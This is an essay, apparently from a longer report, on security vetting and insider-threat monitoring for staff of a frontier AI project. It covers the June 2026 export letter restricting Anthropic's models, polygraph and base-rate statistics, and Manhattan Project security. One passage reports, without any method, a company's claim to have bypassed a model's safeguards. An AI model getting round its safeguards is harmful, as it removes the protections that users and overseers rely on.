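All of this assumes that the engineer is a citizen. Under Executive Order 12968, signed in 1995, only citizens, including naturalized ones, can hold a full clearance. The guidelines don't treat dual citizenship as disqualifying on its own. An agency can give a noncitizen limited access for a specific program if it needs that person's special expertise and investigators can check their previous ten years. Even then, the person may see only what the United States would be willing to release to their home country. A British researcher might qualify, but a Chinese citizen could see almost nothing worth protecting.

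AI companies don't publish the share of their staff who are foreign, so any estimate of how many researchers a citizenship rule would exclude has to rely on figures for the whole field. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published by Just Security, cites a finding by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. CSET separately found that more than half of the country's AI workforce was born abroad. Both figures include people who have since become citizens, and the first also includes Americans who studied overseas. They therefore overstate how many researchers the rule would exclude, though no public figure shows by how much.

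China matters most because it is both the main suspected thief and one of the main sources of talent. Khawam and Schnabel cite a count in which 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Of the AI researchers educated in China, 72 percent worked at US institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came to America for a doctorate have historically stayed, but it sees signs that fewer of the talented ones are choosing to come. If the project excluded Chinese researchers, some would probably go to work for Chinese laboratories, and China would gain their knowledge without spying.

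### The June 2026 export letter

The government can also shut out foreign staff without using the clearance system, and it briefly did so in June 2026. Some officials had already suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, according to reporting by The Information that Khawam and Schnabel recount. Industry objections kept the idea out of Executive Order 14409.

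On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Fable 5, which it had released to the public days earlier, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organizations. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic now needed a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

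The order included deemed exports, so it also covered Anthropic's own staff. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Giving a French researcher in San Francisco access would therefore require a license, just as it would for a customer in Paris. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers, and its foreign employees lost access too. Nearly a week later, many of its staff still didn't know why, according to NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*.

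The officials involved did not publicly claim that an Anthropic employee had leaked anything. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report, adds that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries could use the models. Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass, which revealed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The fear was about what outsiders might do with the models, but the staff lost access because the government had used export law, which divides people by nationality and immigration status.

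That division is also a poor way to predict who will steal secrets. Export rules count permanent residents as US persons. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* explained that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was exempt because he has a green card, although its headline said the opposite. Linwei Ding of Google was a permanent resident, and Abdulrahman Alfozan of OpenAI is one, so a rule like the one in the June letter would have allowed both men to keep working.

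The government reversed itself in two stages. A second letter, on June 26, dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for approved organizations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as also exempting "Anthropic's foreign national employees". The letter changed nothing for Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 without a license but still needed one for Fable 5, which has more safeguards.

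The episode ended after 18 days, on June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

The directive rested on an unusual reading of the law. The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters requiring a license for certain sales. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. It also notes that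 a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but a more general fear of the new models is also a plausible explanation. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 that same month at the administration's request.

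In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't use the voluntary process in the June executive order.

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access in one evening without any individual assessment. In one respect, this was harsher on them than the clearance system, in which someone reads each applicant's file, and those who are refused usually receive reasons and can appeal. But it was also far less intrusive, since nobody asked about their debts, their parents or their opinions.

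### Proposals for vetting company staff

About a week before the letter, Trump had signed a milder memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI. The government's help may include "assisting with personnel vetting," but the memorandum doesn't say which employees the government would check, what it would look for or whether an employee could refuse. Companies can decline to take part, but employees of a company that accepts may have little choice about being vetted.

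The memorandum also forbids national security agencies from using AI to censor speech or conduct unlawful surveillance. This is of limited use to an employee, because the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court and a background check she has consented to is lawful.

The Genesis Mission has its own vetting rule. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires the energy secretary to set up procedures for the "highest standards of vetting and authorization" of people seeking to use the mission's resources. The order doesn't define those standards, require clearances for all users or mention political beliefs. The rule covers outside collaborators as well as federal staff, and universities lead most of the mission's projects, so it could affect graduate students who never see a classified document.

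In January 2026, eleven senators urged the energy secretary to adopt a simpler rule and ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, as New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reports. They argued that vetting can't make a Chinese scientist safe because Chinese law forces citizens to help their country's intelligence services. Such coercion is a real risk, but the imaginary engineer, an American citizen with parents in Shanghai, could also face it. A ban on Chinese citizens wouldn't cover her, so if vetting can't deal with coercion, the argument leads toward suspecting people for their ancestry.

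Pressure grew after Alfozan's arrest in October. Mint reports that Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic oversight of AI, warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information. Its chair, Amy Kremer, pointed out that a spy can learn a lot without stealing a model, such as what a company is working on and who its partners are. She also called for scrutiny of Jensen Huang's contacts with an alleged Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia describes those contacts as ordinary business. Huang is an American citizen, so a check on foreign staff would miss his case.

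Khawam and Schnabel try to find a middle way. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, they propose that AI companies adopt technology control plans, which defense contractors and chipmakers have used for decades to decide which foreign employees may see what. Each check would depend on how much damage the person could do:

- Most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
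- Those who work with unreleased models, or test models for dangerous cyber or weapons knowledge, would answer questions about regular travel, continuing contacts and financial ties to certain countries.
- The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a clearance, including a detailed questionnaire, some of the 13 guidelines and continuing checks after they start work.

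This is much better than a ban. It would keep most foreign researchers in their jobs and limit the most intrusive questions to a few people. Chinese citizens would still have a harder time, since none of the relevant license exceptions covers them. If a role involved controlled technology, the company would need a license for each Chinese citizen and would have to keep that person away from the work until the license arrived. Arms-export rules are stricter. The policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals, so Khawam and Schnabel expect companies to exclude them from some weapons-related tests.

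The plan works best for model weights. If it also had to protect insights, the top tier could grow to include much of a research team. The plan also has the same gap as export law, because it would not vet permanent residents or citizens.

The employee might also never learn why she failed. California, where most leading AI companies are based, requires employers who commission certain background reports to tell candidates what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and let them request a copy. A counterintelligence specialist told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because the candidate should not see the result. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access, or that Congress override the state's procedures for a narrow set of roles. Although there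 are sound reasons to hide an investigation from a real spy, an innocent engineer would then have less protection than an applicant for a clearance, who can at least expect written reasons and an appeal.

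## How cleared staff are monitored, and how often monitoring errs

If the engineer with parents in Shanghai gets her clearance and joins the project, the government will keep checking her records for as long as she is cleared. The security office can also watch what she does on her work computer.

### Records, trips and contacts

Continuous vetting covers her life outside the office. Software searches seven kinds of records for new information about her: clearance eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit reports and commercial public records (Office of the Director of National Intelligence [ODNI], 2020). An arrest or an unpaid loan can therefore set off an alert. Alerts go to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), whose director said that a drunk-driving charge would come in the next day (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

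DCSA staff first check whether an alert is valid and serious enough to pursue. If it is, investigators gather facts and an adjudicator decides what to do. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, the agency may help the employee deal with the problem, or it may suspend or revoke the clearance.

Smith's *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that in May 2026 DCSA ended periodic reinvestigations of contractors' staff, who now only have to update their security questionnaire every five years. This is less intrusive than the old system in one respect, because credit records don't include what an engineer's neighbors think of her politics. But the government can add new kinds of data, and Route Fifty's *DOD launches 'continuous vetting'* (2021) reported that DCSA expected to do so, potentially including social media activity and links to extremism.

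Databases don't record most friendships, so cleared staff also have to report on themselves. The rules come from a directive by the director of national intelligence, acting as Security Executive Agent (2017). The engineer needs approval before a private trip abroad. She has to report continuing ties of affection with foreigners, including her parents, but not each weekly call. Casual public contact is exempt unless it involves exchanging personal information. On a strict reading, she might have to report a foreign researcher who gave her his phone number after a conference talk.

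If she has top secret access, she must also report a marriage, a live-in partner, a foreign bank account, a foreign roommate who stays more than 30 days, and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more. Her agency assesses these reports and may share them with counterintelligence officers or the police. If she fails to report something, she can lose her clearance even if the trip or friendship was harmless.

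The same directive requires her to report cleared colleagues for heavy drinking, unexplained wealth, or signs of a mental health problem that might affect their ability to keep secrets. She must also report an unwillingness to follow rules and "any activity that raises doubts" about a colleague's eligibility, categories broad enough to cover someone who is merely difficult.

The rules on social media are more protective. An earlier directive (Security Executive Agent, 2016) lets investigators read a cleared employee's public posts, but they can't ask for her passwords, make her log in to a private account, or send her a friend request. They can't take action against her solely because of a post they haven't verified, and they normally can't investigate her friends through her account. But the directive counts anything the public can buy as "publicly available," so an old post in a data broker's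 archive might qualify.

Another rule comes closer to loyalty screening. *Social Media on the SF-86*, a guide on a job site for cleared workers, quotes a federal law on additional reviews of people who already hold clearances. The law covers material that suggests "allegiance to another country" or a "change in ideology". The guide points out that changing your politics is not disqualifying, but to notice a change in someone's ideology, a reviewer must first form a view of what it used to be.

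### Monitoring at work

In October 2011, after Chelsea Manning had given WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of secret documents, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587. It requires every executive agency with access to classified information to run an insider-threat program, and a separate rule extends the requirement to contractors. The order's title, as given in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), refers to classified networks and information sharing, but the programs cover much more.

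According to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), monitoring software on every computer that holds or can access classified national security information must be able to record keystrokes, capture the screen, track copies of files and save the full content of emails and chats. Some agencies can watch a user's screen almost live. Employees sign an agreement acknowledging the monitoring, but the guide advises that only a few people know exactly what triggers an alert.

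The alerts go to an office called a hub, where analysts combine them with records of building entries, travel, foreign contacts, polygraphs and discipline. The guide also lists mental health records and equal opportunity complaints as useful personnel records. If the engineer prints a large file at midnight, an analyst might learn that her team had a deadline the next morning, or that she had just missed a promotion.

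Analysts first try to explain the alert and may open a preliminary inquiry if they can't. If they find signs that classified information has gone to a foreign power, the law requires the agency to tell the FBI immediately. The FBI can then use powers the hub may not have, such as surveillance teams and foreign intelligence warrants. Less serious cases go to offices such as security, human resources or employee counseling.

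The guide also describes safeguards. Hubs are supposed to consult privacy lawyers and protect whistleblowers, many agencies train their staff not to use the program for political purposes, and several review what their own analysts look at. But at some agencies, if the counseling service or the inspector general, who receives complaints about wrongdoing, refuses to give the hub information, a more senior official decides whether the hub gets it. A researcher with doubts about the project's safety might reasonably hesitate to confide in an office that could be overruled.

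The simplest alerts follow fixed rules, such as a ban on copying files to a USB drive. Behavioral analytics software instead builds a profile of each user's normal activity from a few weeks or months of data. It might record when the engineer logs in, which folders she opens and how much she downloads. The software often compares her profile with those of colleagues in similar jobs. It then scores new activity by how far it departs from the pattern, and a high enough score alerts the analysts.

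Monitoring that flags departures from a person's normal pattern works best when people have regular habits. AI researchers change projects, download large datasets and stay up late when a training run fails, so they often look unusual for innocent reasons. A patient spy who copies a few pages every day from the first week can avoid being flagged, because the copying becomes part of the normal pattern.

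### What AI companies already do

John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who advised some AI start-ups, said that many start-ups "just haven't thought about" insider threats "at all", according to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024).

OpenAI has since become much stricter. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* recounts a July 2025 Financial Times report on "information tenting", which means that only certain employees may know about a sensitive project, and they may discuss it only in certain places. OpenAI also installed fingerprint scanners and blocked its computers from connecting to the internet without approval.

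These restrictions came after years of internal complaints. Former employees said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to a November 2026 Reuters report on NDTV. OpenAI replied that it keeps its model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls. One person told Reuters that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. If the former employees are right, OpenAI could still gain a lot of protection just by limiting access, before it needed to look into anyone's private life.

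The companies also train staff to watch for spies. OpenAI has told employees about a stranger at a San Francisco playground who brought a child, befriended a parent from the company and asked about work. Mint reports that the company also warns of agents who offer sex or romance, and tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards in case a spy has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. This training is mostly about being careful around outsiders, which intrudes on employees' privacy much less than having them report on each other.

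Former intelligence officers increasingly work on this. The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, another Reuters report, puts most salaries for counterintelligence jobs at these companies between $200,000 and $500,000. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on OpenAI's board. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director, joined Anthropic's national security advisory council. Some of the methods and likely staff for a state project would therefore already be in place.

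Monitoring tends to be weakest for top executives. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, amid reports about his relationship with an alleged Chinese intelligence asset. A recruiter of security chiefs told Reuters that security teams "don't have a veto" over what executives do. A former security chief of the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML guessed that 90 percent of companies ignore the risk of a spy ensnaring an executive.

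### How many flagged people are spies

Even a fairly accurate system will mostly flag innocent people if spies are rare. Let p be the share of staff who are spies, s the share of spies the system detects, and f the share of innocent staff it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person is a spy is then:

P(spy | flagged) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the share of all staff who are spies and get flagged, and the denominator is the share of all staff who get flagged for any reason.

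Suppose the project has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are spies, and the system detects 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It flags 4 spies and misses one, and it also flags about 250 of the 4,995 innocent people. Each of the roughly 254 flagged people then has about a 1.6 percent chance of being a spy.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many spies a project would have. The Harrises might expect more than five. With 50 spies, or 1 percent of the staff, the chance that a flagged person is a spy rises to 14 percent, so about six in seven flagged people are still innocent. With 5 spies, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.08 percent before half of the flagged people were spies.

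Continuous monitoring also repeats the test, so false alarms accumulate. If the software wrongly flagged a random 5 percent of innocent staff each month, 46 percent of them would have at least one false alarm within a year. In practice, the same people would probably set off many of the false alarms, so the software would flag fewer people, but some of them repeatedly.

Figures on how well these systems work in practice are harder to find. Researchers often test behavioral software on artificial records, because known thefts are few and employers rarely release their logs. A good result on such data doesn't establish how often the software would be wrong about a real research team. DCSA has also faced complaints about its vetting alerts. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was gathering more information on how it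 handles and resolves the alerts, after contractors asked for figures.

Reports of suspicious contacts give a rough comparison. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA received more than 22,000 such reports from contractors and identified about 2,900 incidents in which foreigners sought sensitive information or technology, according to Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry*. That is about one incident for every eight reports, although several reports may describe the same incident. These reports concern outsiders approaching staff, which is far more common than spying by staff, so a system that looks for spies among employees should find fewer real cases per report.

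### The polygraph

The CIA and the NSA give their staff polygraph tests, and a project that relied on these agencies for protection might well do the same. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, such as whether the employee has ever given secrets to an unauthorized person. The examiner judges from changes in these responses whether the employee is lying. If employees fail, the agency may question them further, open an investigation or restrict their access.

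The most thorough assessment of polygraph accuracy is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its committee used 57 studies, all of which tested whether people were lying about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. The committee concluded that, with people who hadn't learned to beat the test, the polygraph can tell lies from truth well above chance but far from perfectly. It expected lower accuracy in screening, where the questions are vague and an honest person may not be sure what counts as a yes.

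To show what this means for catching spies, the committee imagined testing 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, with a test that had an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The committee thought 0.90 was better than a real screening polygraph could achieve. The table compares the committee's two results with the example above.

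| Test | Staff | Spies | People flagged | Spies among them | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring example | 5,000 | 5 | 254 | 4 | 1.6% |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 10,000 | 10 | 1,606 | 8 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph set to avoid false alarms | 10,000 | 10 | 41 | 2 | 4.9% |

The agency can choose how strong a response counts as failing, but it will either put about 1,600 loyal people under suspicion or let 8 of the 10 spies pass. The committee found this choice unacceptable for screening at the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

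The same test is much more useful when there is already a reason for suspicion. If half of 10,000 criminal suspects are guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who fail are guilty, depending on the test's setting. The National Research Council found that the share of guilty people in the group affects the results far more than the test's accuracy does. It said its conclusions apply to any test of similar accuracy, which would include behavioral software that performed no better than the hypothetical polygraph in its example.

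The errors may also affect some people more than others. The committee cited evidence that honest people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others already believe they are guilty. If the project treated Chinese-born staff as likely spies, the engineer might be more likely to fail for that reason alone. But a trained spy might learn to control the responses the polygraph measures.

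### Why false alarms lead to more data

The obvious way for an analyst to find the 4 spies among 254 names is to collect more information. Suppose the hub checks all 254 against a different set of records, with the same accuracy as the first check. On average, about 3 spies and 12 innocent people fail both checks, so each of them has about a 20 percent chance of being a spy. For anyone who also fails a third check of this kind, the chance is about 80 percent.

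This is a good reason to collect more data, which also benefits innocent staff. An analyst who can see the engineer's work schedule may clear her in a minute. The National Insider Threat Task Force similarly argues that personnel files can explain odd behavior and make an investigation unnecessary. It also notes that some agencies monitor unclassified networks partly to get more context, though the standards don't specifically require it.

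However, each further check also clears some spies. After the third, only about half of the original five remain on the list. The calculation also assumes that the checks' errors are independent, which they often won't be. The engineer's visits to her parents, her calls to them and the money she sends them could show up in travel, contact and bank records. Three checks might then flag her for one innocent fact, that her parents live abroad, and an analyst could mistake this for strong evidence. People with family abroad would be especially exposed to this error.

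Missed spies also create pressure to collect more data. If the fifth spy steals a secret, investigators will look for the record that could have revealed him, and the project will be tempted to start collecting that record on everyone. A security officer will also expect far more blame for overlooking a spy than for delaying an innocent researcher's work.

But the task force warns that a hub can lose important details in a flood of irrelevant data, and analysts' time is expensive. Both are reasons to limit the data a hub takes in, though AI could weaken this limit by making records cheaper to read. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that DCSA is already trying to have AI make "these little tiny decisions" in background checks and then bring the results to a human. If monitoring worked the same way, the people reviewing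 alerts could correct many false alarms, but they would be less likely to notice a spy the software had missed.

### What defenders say

Defenders of monitoring can reply that a flag prompts a review and doesn't establish guilt. In the example, the project would have to review about 5 percent of its staff. If most reviews took an analyst a few hours, that would be little work for catching 4 out of 5 spies in a project whose secrets were as valuable as its supporters believe. The research council's committee similarly held that, if agencies used the polygraph at all, a failed test should lead to further investigation, not punishment.

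Early warning can also matter a great deal. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* describes an alert about a clearance holder with alleged ties to known or suspected terrorists, which led to an arrest. DCSA confirmed the alert eight years before the person's next scheduled reinvestigation. Under the old system, the person might have kept a clearance for most of that time. The agency chose this case to show that its system works, so it is little evidence of how often alerts are wrong.

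This defense depends on what happens during and after the review. An analyst who quietly clears the engineer does her little harm, but a suspended clearance keeps her from her work, and suspicion may follow her even if she gets the clearance back. The rule that any doubt counts against the employee makes this worse, because an investigation often can't prove that someone is not a spy. In medicine, a worrying screening result often leads to a more accurate second test, but the committee found no such test to follow the polygraph.

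Monitoring may also deter people it would never have caught. The committee thought polygraph screening probably does this to some extent, though it based that view on field reports and indirect evidence. The effect depends more on people believing in the test than on its accuracy. An employee thinking of taking files to a start-up might decide not to risk it, while a trained agent would probably be harder to deter. The belief can be dangerous if managers share it, because they may relax other precautions around staff who have passed. The committee also warned that good people may leave or never apply because they fear a false result.

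The Energy Department later cut its polygraph program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006 and 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. So a government can reduce its monitoring of staff, even at nuclear weapons laboratories, though the department kept the test for the most sensitive jobs.

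## How the Manhattan Project screened and watched its people

The nuclear weapons laboratories inherited their secrecy from the Manhattan Project, which relied on fences, paper files and undercover agents. The project had no credit databases or monitoring software.

Some of the Manhattan Project's security rules are older than the Army's involvement. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, physicists who had fled Europe asked their American colleagues in 1939 to stop publishing on uranium fission, the atom-splitting that would power the bomb. The Americans refused at first, but in 1940, with Europe at war, a scientists' committee persuaded most of them to withhold sensitive papers. That June, the government's uranium committee joined a new federal body for weapons research, which had modeled its rules on the Army's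 and Navy's. The uranium program then had to compartmentalize information, classify sensitive material and get a clearance for every employee.

The Army took over the program in 1942, partly because the program's leaders thought it could keep a secret better than anyone else in wartime. Army intelligence assigned Major John Lansdale, a lawyer in civilian life, to protect the project from spies. He set up a half-secret group in the Pentagon and had an officer in each regional command report directly to him, bypassing the general in charge. In 1943 the project added its own intelligence section, which grew to eleven branch offices from New York to Pasadena.

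Late that year the War Department decided to leave more domestic counterintelligence, including the files on individuals, to the regional commands. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, responded by moving Lansdale's group into the project and creating a special detachment of the Army's Counter Intelligence Corps. Groves was now responsible for both building the bomb and investigating the people who built it, so he could overrule his own security officers when he needed a scientist.

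The secrecy was aimed mainly at Germany and Japan. But OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), an Energy Department history, explains that security officials also tried to keep the bomb secret from the Soviet Union, then an ally.

### A few hundred agents and half a million workers

The detachment started with 25 officers and 137 enlisted agents and grew within about a year to 148 officers and 161 enlisted agents, according to Tagg (2016), *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project*. These figures don't include the guards. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, the military police alone grew from about 200 to almost 500, according to OSTI.

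*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes its figures from a once-secret personnel report. The project employed 125,310 people at its peak in 1944, or about 400 for each member of the detachment. Construction workers came and went quickly, with a monthly turnover of around 20 percent at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, so Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb during the war, roughly one in every 250 Americans.

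Tagg writes that Lansdale was responsible for 400,000 background investigations. If the detachment had done them all, each member would have completed about 1,300, so most can't have been very thorough. For most workers, a check probably meant searching the FBI's files for their names or fingerprints. The FBI did so many of these searches for the whole military that it turned a sports arena in Washington into a filing room, and by 1944 it held about 10 million fingerprint records. Wellerstein writes that Hanford and Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, rejected a huge number of applicants.

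Agents looked more closely at people whose first check raised doubts or found too little information. These were often scientists who had recently arrived from countries under German or Italian control.

In 1943, as suspected espionage cases increased, Groves sent some of the agents undercover into the project's offices, laboratories and plants. They set up listening posts and searched suspects' personnel records. Permanent surveillance squads also followed people, using telephoto lenses and hidden recorders. They posed as painters, exterminators and gamblers, according to a declassified page quoted in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014). One agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years.

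Agents accompanied J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and three other leading physicists almost continuously as bodyguards. One security officer suggested that Oppenheimer's guards should also monitor him.

The best figures on what the agents investigated come from the Manhattan District History, a secret 36-volume account that Groves commissioned in late 1944. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, lists the main categories:

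| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Information passed to people not authorized to have it | More than 1,500 |
| General inquiries into suspected subversion | More than 1,000 |
| Suspected sabotage | About 200 |
| Suspected espionage | About 100 |

Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. Agents usually reprimanded the employee, mentioned the Espionage Act and told them not to do it again. There were about three leak cases for every thousand workers, so either leaks were impressively rare or most careless talk never reached the agents. There were about ten inquiries into subversion for each suspected espionage case, and some of those suspects were surely innocent too. Batvinis (2014), in *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*, reposts a newspaper article that calls the hundred espionage cases confirmed, but the History describes them only as suspected.

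### Work and home under guard

Groves called compartmentalization the heart of security. He thought it also made people work harder by keeping them from satisfying their curiosity about other people's jobs. The Army applied it to far more than research, splitting up blueprints so that nobody could work out a plant's purpose from any one of them and spreading orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Most workers didn't know what their plant made. At one uranium plant, officials gave workers a plausible but false explanation.

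Laboratories also needed permission to share information with each other. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, agreed on what information Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange. They named the people who could share it and barred some subjects, including production schedules. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to visit Chicago.

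Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, left Los Alamos after about a month because he decided he would be more useful to the war effort at his old job. He said the security policy depressed him and that working under it was like doing a difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back."

People inside Los Alamos could talk about their work more freely than those in most of the project. Oppenheimer held a weekly meeting where scientists discussed the laboratory's problems. Groves complained that they talked too much about the wider project, and he and Oppenheimer compromised by letting scientists attend but not technicians, according to OSTI.

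In return, Los Alamos was more closed to the outside world. Fences surrounded the town, and a second fence with an alarm and floodlights surrounded the technical area. From December 1943, censors read the mail. Security staff also monitored long-distance calls, reviewed telegrams and restricted travel. The Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) adds that nobody could travel between the project's sites without Groves's permission.

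### How the system reached outsiders

The first outsiders the system affected were the workers' families. Censors read the replies to employees' letters home as well as the letters themselves, and the relatives had not agreed to this. In Nuclear Museum's *Alfred Zeltmann's Interview*, a soldier at Los Alamos recalls that a mail censor gave him instructions after his wife complained that his letters weren't very warm. The story shows that the censor was paying attention to his marriage.

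The project also monitored the press. Its staff, including several members of the Women's Army Corps, eventually reviewed about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for anything that might reveal the secret. On June 28, 1943, the federal Office of Censorship asked all editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of substances that included uranium and plutonium. Compliance was voluntary, and the request mostly worked. When a Washington Post columnist wrote that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, censorship officials quickly got the story withdrawn. This protected a military secret, but it also kept readers from learning that senators had questions about how the Army was spending the money.

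Agents even looked into sermons. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South compared the energy in a small amount of uranium-235 to the greater power of God. Agents traced the comparison to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

Most of Congress knew nothing about the project either. In 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year, War Department officials briefed seven congressional leaders, who hid the money from their colleagues. In February 1945, Representative Albert Engel asked about rumors of waste, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson and another congressman persuaded him not to object on the House floor. In May, Engel and four other members toured Oak Ridge.

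These measures reached many people but did most of them little harm. The politically suspect had much more to lose.

### The Berkeley cases

The Radiation Laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on separating uranium for the bomb. In early 1943, the FBI and Army agents discovered that some of its employees were giving information to members of the Communist Party, who passed it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. A leading party member had earlier advised one employee to stay in his job so he could learn about the secret work.

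The laboratory fired the suspects. When possible, the Army then drafted them and gave them harmless assignments where it could keep watching them. The draft let security officers remove a young man from secret work without proving that he had done anything wrong.

Giovanni Rossi Lomanitz was one of those the Army drafted. He had come to Berkeley at 18 to study under Oppenheimer and then worked at the Radiation Laboratory. According to the Nuclear Museum, he became involved with the local Communist Party and helped organize a chapter of a union, the Federation of Architects, Engineers, Chemists and Technicians. He was a close friend of Joseph Weinberg, whom investigators suspected of spying. The Counter Intelligence Corps made sure the Army drafted him in 1943, although Oppenheimer and the laboratory's director, Ernest Lawrence, tried to get him a deferment.

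Lomanitz's politics continued to cause him trouble after the war. *G. Rossi Lomanitz*, an oral history from the American Institute of Physics, covers his appearance before the House Committee on Un-American Activities, his 1950 indictment for contempt of Congress, his acquittal and his blacklisting from academic work.

The union came under suspicion as well. In August 1943 Oppenheimer told Army security that a union official had recruited a friend of his to pass information from the laboratory to the Soviets. If that was true, agents had good reason to investigate the official, but a scientist who joined the union over pay or working hours could now look like part of a spy ring.

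Oppenheimer eventually named the friend as Haakon Chevalier, who taught French literature at the university and did not work on the project. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the university dismissed Chevalier soon afterwards, though he probably never passed on any secrets.

In 1944 the laboratory fired another scientist after he met Soviet consular officials. The official history treats the meeting as espionage. The scientist appears to have been Martin Kamen, a codiscoverer of carbon-14, who always denied spying and in 1955 won a libel case over newspaper reports accusing him of it. The Berkeley investigations stopped some real leaks, but they also ended the war work of people whose guilt nobody ever established.

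### The spies who got through

The secrecy succeeded against Germany and Japan. Neither country got a spy into the project, and investigators found no sabotage that they could definitely trace to enemy agents. It's hard to know how much the project's own security contributed, because the United States caught most German spies quickly anyway.

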